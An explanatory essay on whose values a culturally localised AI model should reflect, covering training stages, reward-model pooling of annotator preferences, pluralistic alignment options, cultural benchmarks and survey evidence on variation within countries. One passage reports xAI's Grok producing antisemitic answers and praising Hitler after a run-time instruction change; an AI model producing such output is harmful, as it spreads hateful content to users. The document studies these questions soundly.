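# Whose values a culturally localised AI model should reflect, and whether local advisory boards can decide

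## What it means to localise an AI model's values

Cultural localisation means adapting an AI model's language, knowledge, manners and value judgements to a particular country or community. Most people who encounter it do so through a chatbot that answers in their own language. But people also ask chatbots how strict to be with a child, whether to lend money to a cousin and what they owe an ageing parent. Views on these questions differ both between countries and within them.

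Companies and governments have started to localise AI models' values deliberately. OpenAI's policy, set out in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), is that AI should speak local languages with local accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". The company has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. Someone then has to decide what a country's norms and values are. One option is a local advisory board, a standing group of people from the country who advise the developer on how its model should behave there.

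### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a system into six stages, from collecting data to updating the finished product. Values can enter the model at several of these stages, three of which matter most here.

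In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of behaving. Its patterns about family life come from whatever people happen to have written about families, and most of that writing is in English in the usual training collections. Nobody writes a particular view of family life into the model at this stage.

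Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of the answers they want, then reward it for desirable answers and penalise it for undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards depend on people's judgements, often those of annotators whom the developer pays to rate or compare answers. Many developers also write a model constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. OpenAI's version is the Model Spec. Post-training does the most to shape the model's manners, refusals and value judgements.

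The last stage at which a model can be localised is run time, when the company that operates a chatbot, or a business that builds a product on it, can place instructions before the user's question. These might tell the model that it is serving schoolchildren in Jakarta. This method does not change the model itself, and it is tempting because it is cheap.

These instructions can conflict, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks them. A small set of hard rules applies to everyone. A larger set of defaults ranks below them, and these are the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when neither the user nor the business has stated a preference. Much of the argument about cultural localisation is about these defaults. For example, someone who asks about their family rarely says which society's idea of a family the answer should assume, so the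 assistant relies on a default.

Developers call all this shaping alignment, which means making a model behave as some set of people intend or value, but the term doesn't specify which people. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, complain that researchers have no consistent definition of it, so readers cannot tell what developers should align a model to, or with whom. They cite a 2022 paper on training with human feedback, in which OpenAI's researchers thought it impossible to train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once". The researchers said they had aimed at one reference group for one application, and that their model reflected their own preferences as well as their labellers'. So a model can be well aligned in the technical sense and still give advice that seems foreign to most people in Surabaya, if the people who shaped its training had different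 ideas about families.

### Translation, local facts and values

Translation changes a text's language but leaves its cultural setting in place. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), a project to adapt tests of AI agents to other languages, includes a question about returning bottles on a road trip. Machine translation put the question into good Korean but kept the American highways and imperial units. Reviewers rewrote it with Korean routes, metric units and a Korean recycling reward, and changed the date to a time when such rewards were available.

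That repair mostly involved local facts. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, tests models on such facts with 2,156 questions in 12 languages. The questions cover laws, dates, measurements and other things that vary by place, but they don't mention the place. A developer can get these facts wrong, and the mistake matters when the subject is the legal age of marriage or the number for an ambulance. But once the place is known, there is usually an answer to look up.

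Values are harder to localise than regulations, and some of the technical literature blurs the difference. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) distinguishes "universal" knowledge, which should be the same in every language, from "culturally-adaptive" knowledge, which should vary with local norms, cultural contexts or regulations. The paper usefully warns that training a model to be consistent across languages can improve its universal knowledge but worsen its culturally-adaptive knowledge. However, adapting to a norm is very different from adapting to a regulation. A regulation has a text and a date, whereas a local norm is a standard of conduct that many, but not all, members of a community hold or expect one another to follow. A developer can localise a tax rule by reporting the law, but localising advice on whether to obey one's father means taking a view on a matter that fathers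 and children dispute.

This kind of case can easily fall outside the categories in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI promises that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". That rule is sensible for a history lesson, but it is little help with advice to raise a grievance through an aunt instead of confronting an uncle, because such advice is neither a tone nor a fact.

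### A family dispute in Indonesian

*AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (Barkin, 2026), an article that The Jakarta Post republished from The Conversation, opens with an example from Indonesia. Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesian society for more than 30 years, describes a friend there who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply was fluent and appropriate in tone. It advised him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin objects that this advice centres individual autonomy, whereas Indonesian social life tends to give more weight to consensus and family harmony. His friend noticed the mismatch, but Barkin thinks many users would not, because good Indonesian prose does not show that its assumptions come from elsewhere.

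Barkin then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini his own questions, in English and Indonesian, about other concepts, including *malu*. Dictionaries translate *malu* as "shame" or "embarrassment", while anthropologists describe it as closer to a shared awareness of one's place among other people. A person may feel *malu* when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. All three systems acknowledged this social side when asked to define the word, but when a scenario merely used it, they treated *malu* as a private emotion to manage with self-reflection and confidence-building.

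This evidence is thin. The family dispute is one conversation, reported second-hand, and the rest depends on one researcher's prompts and his reading of the answers. Barkin started the research shortly after the release of ChatGPT, according to the University of Puget Sound, where he teaches, so some of the answers may come from models that have since been replaced. The family dispute is still a good illustration because it is ordinary, nobody in it is malicious, and no fact in the reply is wrong.

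The *malu* result suggests that the systems had the local knowledge but did not use it unprompted. That fits with *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues, 2025), which found that models often fall back on English-centred answers in other languages, but that stating the cultural context in the prompt significantly improves the localised response. Barkin is more pessimistic. He blames training text that comes overwhelmingly from English-language sources (about 90 per cent for Llama 2, an older Meta model), and he regards added layers of regional data as a surface fix. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026), a survey of the research, takes a position between the two, concluding that targeted training can help but that adding languages does not automatically bring cultural competence. The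 size of the bias and the effectiveness of the remedies are questions of measurement, but here it is enough that a developer who wanted a different reply could probably get one. Barkin himself notes that Chinese models, asked about a disagreement at work, tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing, where Western ones recommend speaking directly in private.

Whether the developer *should* change the reply is less obvious than Barkin suggests. *Venting to the machine* (2026), a Jakarta Post editorial, suggests that chatbots fill a gap for Indonesians who are struggling and fear being judged, especially by their closest family and friends. Some of them presumably turn to a chatbot to hear something other than what their family would tell them. A chatbot that began by stressing the importance of family harmony would be more Indonesian but possibly less useful to them.

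### Why every answer takes a side

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a developer cannot make a chatbot politically neutral by having it stay out of a dispute. In their view, a moderate position between two camps is still a political position, and taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They add that even the ideal of neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Their argument is about politics, but it also applies fairly easily to quarrels at home.

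Barkin does not report what his friend's dispute was about, so this invented example uses a case where the ranking of values is easy to see. A daughter has a job offer in another city, and her parents want her to stay. If the chatbot advises her to say plainly what she wants and hold to it, it ranks her preference above peace in the household. If it advises her to wait and let an older relative raise the subject, it reverses that ranking.

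The model could refuse to answer. Fisher and colleagues grant that refusal has merits, because the user can see what has happened and the developer avoids putting out anything controversial. But if nothing changes, the daughter will still be living at home next month, so refusing helps her parents. If she had already signed the contract, refusing would help her instead. A vague reply about how common such disagreements are has much the same effect while appearing to be an answer.

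Listing the views, which Fisher and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism" after the philosopher John Rawls, looks fairer, but someone must decide which views are reasonable enough to include. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people rate AI answers on contested issues, compares this problem to the one Wikipedia's editors face when they decide which positions are too "fringe" to appear. The problem is harder for a chatbot because it must respond to arbitrary questions. In a family dispute, a list of options also leaves the decision to the daughter, although she and her parents disagree about whether it is hers alone. Asking her first what *she* wants has the same flaw, in a milder form.

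*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) sorts chatbots' answers to contested questions into three groups: those that take a position, refuse, or assert a default, which the scoring instructions describe as "a position dressed as neutrality". An answer counts as taking a position if it says, as its own assessment, that both sides have real merit, but as a refusal if it sets out both sides and attributes every view to other people. The advice Barkin's friend received seems to belong with the defaults, because it presented one idea of a healthy family as plain good sense.

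Some answers are still less partisan than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A chatbot that asks whether the parents depend on their daughter's income assumes less than one that tells her to cut them off. But it would be undesirable for answers to have no influence at all. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out that a machine that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so. Developers can make the default answer lean less, or disclose how it leans, but they still have to choose which way it leans.

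### Three questions about the choice

If a developer decides to fit its family advice to Indonesia, it first has to say whose norms it means. The daughter and her parents are all Indonesian, and Indonesians differ by religion, island, class and generation. A rule such as "respect family harmony" may describe what most of them say they value while settling the dispute in favour of the older ones. Localising by country is convenient for a company that sells by country, but that doesn't make the country the right unit for advice about families.

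If the daughter writes that her father hits her, few people would want the chatbot to advise patience, even if her community widely expected it. Rules that no local adaptation may override are called a floor. OpenAI already has one, which includes human safety and human rights. Where to set the floor is also disputed, because a very high floor leaves little to localise and a low one gives people little protection from a local majority.

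At present, OpenAI's staff largely choose the values ChatGPT reflects. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. The company also collects feedback from the public. OpenAI concedes that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer", and that greater intelligence will not tell a model which trade-offs to make. If no expertise can settle these questions, expertise is a poor reason for leaving them to the company. Moving the work to the country concerned does not settle who should choose either. *Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, looks at locally built models in Brazil, India and Africa and notes that arguments can arise there too over who should govern a model and what it should contain.

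The last question is separate from the first two, though they are easy to confuse because people who dislike a model's values usually also dislike who picked them. A well-read employee in San Francisco might rewrite the Indonesian default so that the new advice is excellent: it takes the family seriously, it protects the daughter, and users of all ages prefer it. The values would be good, but no one in Indonesia gave the employee the right to choose them, and no one there could reverse the decision if the next employee were less well read. A panel that Indonesians had chosen fairly, and could dismiss, might still adopt a rule that served daughters badly. That would be a poor choice even though the way of making it was legitimate, or at least closer to it.

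Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision-maker legitimate, but on most accounts satisfying users is not enough. If users like a model's answers, that is some evidence that its values are good, but it does not show whether the developer was entitled to choose them. The same distinction applies to advisory boards. A developer might set one up because its members know things about Indonesian families that the developer does not, or because they have some standing to speak for other Indonesians. A board of distinguished anthropologists could have a great deal of this knowledge without any standing to speak for Indonesians.

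## How local norms are trained into a model and measured

Barkin's friend in Indonesia got Western advice in good Indonesian. A developer could try to change that advice by altering the text the model learns from, the human judgements that shape its answers, its constitution, its run-time instructions or the filters around it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, compare these methods by the access, computing power and expertise they require. They worry that governments and companies will use them for censorship, but the methods work the same way whatever values a developer chooses.

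### Where local norms can enter

The company that pre-trains a model decides which text to keep. It may use crude rules, such as lists of blocked websites and banned words, or trained classifiers that pick out pages of the desired quality. It could localise the model at this stage by adding more Indonesian text. Nobody outside the company can do this, and it costs far more than any later change because it requires repeating pre-training, but it also changes the model most deeply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models partly mirror the opinions in their training text, and Ball and Hackemann point out that a model cannot supply information missing from that text unless someone adds it later. However, the developer has little control over which norms come with the added text, because it contains whatever Indonesians with the time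 and freedom to publish have written.

Post-training uses annotators' comparisons between pairs of answers. The developer chooses the annotators and their instructions, and both affect the result. This method requires a moderate to large amount of computing power and access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a university or ministry can use it on a model whose weights are public. The change persists in every later conversation, but it is shallower than the changes made in pre-training, and further training can undo it.

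A model constitution also works through post-training, but the developer supplies written principles instead of annotators' choices. In one version, the model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and the developer trains it further on the resulting preferences. In another, the model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers. Changing a principle is cheaper than collecting thousands of new comparisons, though the developer still has to retrain the model. A constitution is also easier to argue about, because anyone can read and object to a sentence such as "give weight to the wishes of parents", whereas the same preference spread across 50,000 comparisons is hard to find.

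The chatbot's operator, or a business building on it, can change run-time instructions immediately, at almost no cost and with little expertise. Ball and Hackemann class this kind of control as superficial, but it can have unintended effects. After xAI's Grok was told, among other things, to be more "politically incorrect", it produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's question or the model's answer and block what they classify as forbidden. The operator controls them, and they are fairly cheap to run once someone has trained them. A filter could stop a chatbot from telling an Indonesian user to cut off his relatives, but it couldn't write better advice, so filters are more useful for enforcing minimum standards than for localising manners or values. In general, the people with the least money and access get the tools that change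 the model least. A small business in Surabaya, for example, can write instructions for a model but cannot change what the model learned about families.

### From comparisons to a single score

A developer can't ask annotators about every answer a chatbot might give. It therefore uses their comparisons to build a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual method, which uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

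P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

Here x is the user's question, A and B are two answers, and r is the score. The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. The developer adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the annotators' actual choices, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this brings the model's predicted win rates into line with those in the data.

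Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to the daughter with the job offer. Answer A advises her to speak plainly, and answer B advises her to wait for an older relative to raise the subject. In one group of 80 annotators, 90 per cent prefer A, and in the other group of 20, 90 per cent prefer B, so A is chosen by 72 + 2 = 74 people. The reward model then scores A higher than B by ln(74/26), or about 1.05.

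A would have led by 2.20 if the developer had used only the larger group, and B would have led by the same margin if the developer had used only the smaller one. The pooled model puts A ahead for everyone, and the smaller group's strong preference for B only reduces A's lead. Nobody could tell from the score that there were two groups, because a hundred annotators with no division between them would have produced the same score if 74 had chosen A.

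The next stage can make this worse. The developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, training that fully reaches its objective gives odds of e^(1.05/β) to 1 in favour of A, where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the chatbot gives answer A 74 per cent of the time, as in the data. When β is 0.25, it gives answer A more than 98 per cent of the time and answer B, the advice to wait, less than 2 per cent of the time.

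However, the reward model also takes the user's question as input. If members of the smaller group write in their own language or mention their religion, the reward model can learn to score answers to them differently, given enough comparisons of that kind. This helps Indonesians in a worldwide pool more than it helps a minority within Indonesia, because the daughter and her father both write in Indonesian.

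There is evidence that real groups lose views in this way. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups had consistent rules for judging some content unsafe when the majority had labelled it safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn those rules. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes pooling judgements as standard practice and cites experiments in which the trained model's behaviour depended on the mix of annotators and on how developers handled their disagreements. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this doesn't help because the method still doesn't address whose preferences count.

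One remedy is to train a reward model for each community, but small communities supply few comparisons, and some of those will be mistakes. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes using a worldwide reward model to decide how much weight each minority judgement should get. The more strongly the worldwide model favours an answer that minority annotators rejected, the less weight their judgement gets, because the method treats the disagreement as a sign of probable error. This is statistically reasonable, but it also discounts the largest cultural differences, even though the method is designed to preserve such differences.

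Whether pooling is a mistake depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators are an extension of the designers, they should apply the designers' idea of what is harmful, and disagreement suggests that their instructions were unclear. If they provide evidence about some fact, averaging can cancel out their errors. If they have authority of their own, pooling amounts to taking a vote, and a developer needs a reason why the majority should decide how a minority handles family quarrels. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. It appeals to Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, but admits that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to reward models. Even without the theorem, the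 choice to pool was not neutral here, because it favoured answer A.

### Three responses to a contested question

A developer that doesn't want its model to give the majority's answer everywhere has to decide what the model should do instead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three options, which later surveys use.

A model can adopt the answer of one specified community, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerable pluralism. The model would advise the daughter to wait if told to answer from the standpoint of a household that leaves such matters to its elders. This is what most people seem to mean by cultural localisation. It requires someone to choose the communities, and if the labels are too broad, the model may miss differences among the people they describe. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns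 that a model can also respond to a label by drawing on stereotypes. The developer therefore needs to know what people in that community think, because a change in the model's answer is not enough to show success.

Alternatively, the model can show the range of reasonable answers. This is called Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They suggest surveying people, grouping similar replies and setting a minimum level of support. In the example above, 26 of the 100 annotators preferred the advice to wait, so a threshold of 20 per cent would include that advice and one of 30 per cent would leave it out. Too low a threshold gives weak positions more prominence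 than they deserve. The method is technically feasible without a large system, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give such a range of answers.

The remaining option is distributional pluralism, in which the model varies its answers in proportion to opinion in a population. It would recommend plain speaking 74 times in 100 and waiting 26 times. Sorensen and colleagues see this as useful for simulating a population or trying out a survey, which is sensible. But it is a strange way to give advice, because the daughter asks once and the answer she gets depends on chance rather than on anything about her family.

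A model can also match a population's overall opinion while making large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer a certain option. A model that swapped the two figures would be badly wrong about both groups, but its overall figure of 50 per cent would still be correct.

For family advice, showing a range of answers and then asking about the user's circumstances seems the most defensible default, with steering available on request. But this option has the least country-level evidence behind it. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, of which 29 stated both a clear aim and a measured human population to compare the model with. Several tested whether a model could adopt a country's view or match its distribution of opinion, but none tested whether a model could show the range of views within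 a named country.

### Survey scores

Early research measured models' values by asking them questions from opinion polls. GlobalOpinionQA, a 2023 dataset, combined questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center so that researchers could compare a model's answers with those of people in different countries. Tao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT models' answers consistently leaned towards self-expression values. Telling a model which culture to answer for brought its answers closer to those of some countries, but this didn't help with others or made the bias worse.

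Later work made such comparisons look less reliable. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models produced very similar values for every country, close to the middle of nearly every scale and far from the survey data. So a country whose people were near the middle would appear well represented by accident.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models had stable cultural values to measure. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They then changed the format but not the meaning of the questions, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of national averages was 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's answers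 by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

They also asked models to choose between job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express contrasting values, such as individualism and collectivism. Several models' apparent preferences changed markedly when they had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating. In another experiment, the researchers told models to answer as people from particular countries. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers differed from people's about six times as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this to about twice as much, so Mexicans' answers would still have been a better guide to what Indonesians thought than those of a model told to answer as an Indonesian.

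Khan and colleagues tested an earlier claim that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. They got a similar pattern when they forced the model to favour one country in each pair. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it for every pair among 11 countries.

These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Human answers to surveys also shift with wording and format, so some instability is normal. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that cultural testing is worthless, and they recommend that researchers publish their methods before running a test. A survey-style score covers only one model's answers to particular questions in a particular format. If a developer compares scores in the same format before and after training, and repeats the comparison in several other formats, the scores can show that training changed those answers.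 They can't show that the model holds Indonesian values in general. Khan and colleagues found that agreement on one or two cultural dimensions predicted agreement on the rest little better than chance. A good score on a few survey questions is therefore weak evidence of how the model would advise the daughter.

### Tests built from local material

Newer tests rely more on local sources and realistic situations, but they still tend to use nations as the unit of analysis. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* cites a survey of 105 cultural benchmarks that concentrate on majority populations and dominant languages.

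In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) retrained language models on values that Sri Lankans endorsed in a survey. The online survey was offered in Sinhala, Tamil and English and received 205 valid responses. The team kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half of respondents endorsed. They used GPT-5 Mini to turn Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how the situation supported one of the values, and machine-translated these into Sinhala. They trained three small open models on most of this material, mixed with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

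The test has 1,000 items in English and Sinhala. Each item presents two statements, and the model marks the first, the second, both or neither as justifiable. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after training. "Partial" training adjusts only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation.

| Model and type of training | English, before → after | Sinhala, before → after |
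|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, full | 0.729 → 0.925 | 0.491 → 0.801 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, partial | 0.729 → 0.739 | 0.491 → 0.841 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, partial | 0.726 → 0.736 | 0.563 → 0.735 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, partial | 0.813 → 0.730 | 0.655 → 0.408 |

The gains in the first three rows may have little to do with Sri Lankan values. With partial training, the Qwen models improved greatly in Sinhala and hardly at all in English, although both versions of the test cover the same values. This suggests that the models mostly got better at Sinhala, or at giving answers in the required form. Before training, 18.2 per cent of the smaller Qwen model's outputs were not valid answers. Full training raised its English score too, which is better evidence that it learned something about the values. Aya-Expanse got worse in both languages, which Muthugala and colleagues attribute to a training recipe that did not suit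 it.

Among the models Muthugala and colleagues did not retrain, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.953, Kimi-K2 0.925 and Grok-4.3 0.919, all higher than any of the retrained models. Naming Sri Lanka in the prompt made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that many of their 40 values, which include health, hospitality and determination, overlap with values people recognise almost everywhere. A developer therefore can't learn much from a high score about how well a model handles what is distinctive about Sri Lanka.

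A bigger problem with the survey is that its respondents were 205 volunteers from a population of nearly 22 million. The calculated margin of error is about five percentage points at the unusually low confidence level of 85 per cent, and it does not account for who chose to take part. The 50 per cent rule also repeats the pooling problem, because a value held by every member of a minority and by nobody else would never pass it. Tamil speakers could answer the survey, but there is no Tamil training data or Tamil test. Every training example shows a situation supporting a value, so the model is not trained on conflicts between two values, which is what makes the daughter's case hard.

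Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to deal with such conflicts in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. They assembled 4,750 pairs of questions and answers in 14 languages and separated issues with an accepted standard from issues on which people reasonably differ. A good answer must hold to the accepted standard if there is one. Otherwise, it must respect local law and feeling, include the relevant perspectives and avoid pushing one side. This is a better design than a single list of national values, although its criteria can conflict too. For example, an answer that supports the daughter's right to leave may supply a missing perspective but offend local feeling. The design also tests only whether a model can judge someone else's answer, and a model that does this well might still give poor advice.

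The form of the answer matters a great deal. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of roughly 30 million in southern Nigeria. They used local sources and checked each question with native speakers. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. Eight models answered all the questions as multiple choice, with wrong options that included Western assumptions and generalisations about Africa. The models also answered a sample of 59 as open questions, in a few sentences each, and a native-speaking linguist marked these answers.

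On the 59 shared questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully accurate explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, scored 97.2 and 26.0 per cent. No other model gave a fully accurate explanation more than 4.5 per cent of the time, including AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained for African languages. For most models, the explanations were about as inaccurate in English as in Igbo, so language was not the main obstacle. Barkin found a similar gap with his questions about *malu*, except that his models could define the concept but failed to apply it.

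Only one person marked the open answers, and most of the eight models are small or superseded, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But a gap of 85 points is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Most of the questions test knowledge, so even a perfect score would not show what a model would advise an Igbo family to do. Uzor and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other models' answers. Its marks agreed closely with the linguist's on language quality (0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (below 0.115), where they were much too high.

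A model also marks the answers in IndQA, the test of Indian culture that OpenAI released in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts helped to create its 2,278 questions, which are in 12 languages and cover ten subjects, from food to law and ethics. For each question, an expert wrote an ideal answer and a list of weighted points that a good answer should include or avoid. The marking model checks the answer against each point. This is easier than judging cultural accuracy unaided, so IndQA's marks are probably more trustworthy than Gemini's marks for the Igbo answers.

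The news site Parameter reported that GPT-5 scored below 40 per cent on IndQA. Low scores were partly built into the test, because OpenAI kept only the questions that a majority of its own strongest models had failed to answer acceptably. The score therefore does not show that GPT-5 gets most things about India wrong. OpenAI says that this selection may put its models at a disadvantage against competitors' models, and that scores in different languages are not comparable because the questions differ. It intends to use IndQA mainly to track improvement within a family of models.

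An expert's ideal answer is a good standard for questions about architecture or cricket, but on ethics or religion it may be one side of a disagreement among Indians. For example, the experts whom OpenAI lists include a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equity, and some Tamil parents would probably disagree with that writer's ideal answer to a question about marriage between castes.

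## Which community counts when people in one country disagree

The Tamil writer and the Tamil parents who disagree about marriage between castes may share a country, a language and a religion, so a developer can't use any of these labels to decide which of them a model should follow. Most cultural research on AI uses the country anyway. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* notes that researchers rarely model culture directly and instead rely on stand-ins such as countries and languages. Researchers can measure how well a country stands in for culture.

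### How much disagreement lies between countries

Statisticians measure how widely answers are spread with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. To find out how much of the disagreement over a norm follows national borders, one can divide the variance of the countries' averages by the variance among all the people in them:

between-country share = variance of country means / total variance

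The share is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if countries differ but people within each country all agree.

Suppose 70 per cent of people in country A approve of young women moving away for work before they marry, and 40 per cent approve in country B, which has the same population. If approval is scored as 1 and disapproval as 0, the overall average is 0.55. Each country's average differs from it by 0.15, so the variance of the country means is 0.15², or 0.0225. The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. The difference between the countries therefore accounts for 0.0225/0.2475, or about 9 per cent, of the variation, and the other 91 per cent is within the two countries.

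If a developer gave each country its own majority's view, the model's default would conflict with the views of the 30 per cent of people in A who disapprove and the 40 per cent in B who approve, which is 35 per cent of everyone. Using A's majority view in both countries would raise that to 45 per cent, with the whole increase in B. Localising by country therefore helps in this example, but it still leaves more than a third of people with a default they reject.

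The share doesn't show whether two countries need different defaults. It was only 9 per cent when the majorities in A and B were on opposite sides, so a low share doesn't mean that borders are irrelevant. If approval were 90 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B, the share would rise to 12 per cent, but the majority would approve in both countries and one default would be enough.

### What surveys of values have found

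The largest pooled evidence comes from management research. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that used the framework of Geert Hofstede, whose 1980 book made national averages the usual way to compare cultures. The framework covers four values: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness (which Hofstede called masculinity) and discomfort with uncertainty. Differences between countries accounted for 16 to 21 per cent of the variance, depending on the value, and differences within countries accounted for the rest.

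Each data point in that analysis was the average of a whole sample, which removes the differences among people in that sample. Country therefore probably explains a smaller share of the variance among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's own data in which country explained only 1 to 7 per cent of the variance in survey answers. On the other hand, they had to merge some countries into regions, such as the Arab countries, which hides any differences between those countries.

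Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three other datasets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. According to a later account of their results, country explained a little over 10 per cent of the variance on average. However, these surveys asked about values in the abstract, so the daughter with the job offer and her father could both rate family and independence as very important and still disagree about the job.

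A third approach measures the cultural distance between countries. In *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They applied it to World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 85 nations, without assuming that any nation was uniform. The scale runs from 0 to a theoretical maximum of 1. For one yes-or-no question and two countries of equal size, the genetic measure equals the between-country share, so A and B would be 0.09 apart. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* used these distances in a study of students on an American business course. The students' home countries were between 0.025 and 0.192 from the United States, so even the most distant overlapped heavily with it.

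Unlike these studies, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) was designed with chatbots in mind. It presents Re3Culture, a dataset built from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The researchers screened participants for long experience of their community, then sought a spread of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups. On a standard values questionnaire, the average distance between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Each community had only about 150 participants, so some of the groups must have been small, and small groups tend to differ by chance. But single demographic groups also matched their community's full sample less well than random subsets did, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

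### Why countries differ more on some norms than others

These averages combine norms that vary widely between countries with norms that hardly vary. Fischer and Schwartz found that values concerning autonomy, relationships and competence were important to people everywhere. Only conformity values seemed to be shared within a culture but not with outsiders. Related values are also prominent in the best-known map of world values, by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. According to *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*, one of the map's two axes runs from traditional societies, which stress religion, deference to authority and ties between parents and children, to secular ones, which stress them less.

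A country is a good guide to a norm only when people within it largely agree and people elsewhere think differently. Laws and school systems can produce both conditions because they mostly apply within one country. This probably explains much of the pattern for religion and sexuality. A state can establish a church or ban a sexual relationship, its schools can teach the approved view, and neighbours can see who complies. People who disagree have reasons to keep quiet, in surveys as well as in public, so the agreement may look greater than it is. People need kindness and competence wherever they live, so they value them without the state telling them to.

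If 95 per cent of people in country A approved of a practice and 10 per cent did in country B, differences between the countries would account for about 72 per cent of the variation in views. A model that reflected each country's majority view would then conflict with the views of only 5 per cent of people in A and 10 per cent in B. So the numerical case for localising by country is strongest for the norms on which countries differ most. But people who dissent from these norms also have the fewest others on their side, and they may need protection from the majority.

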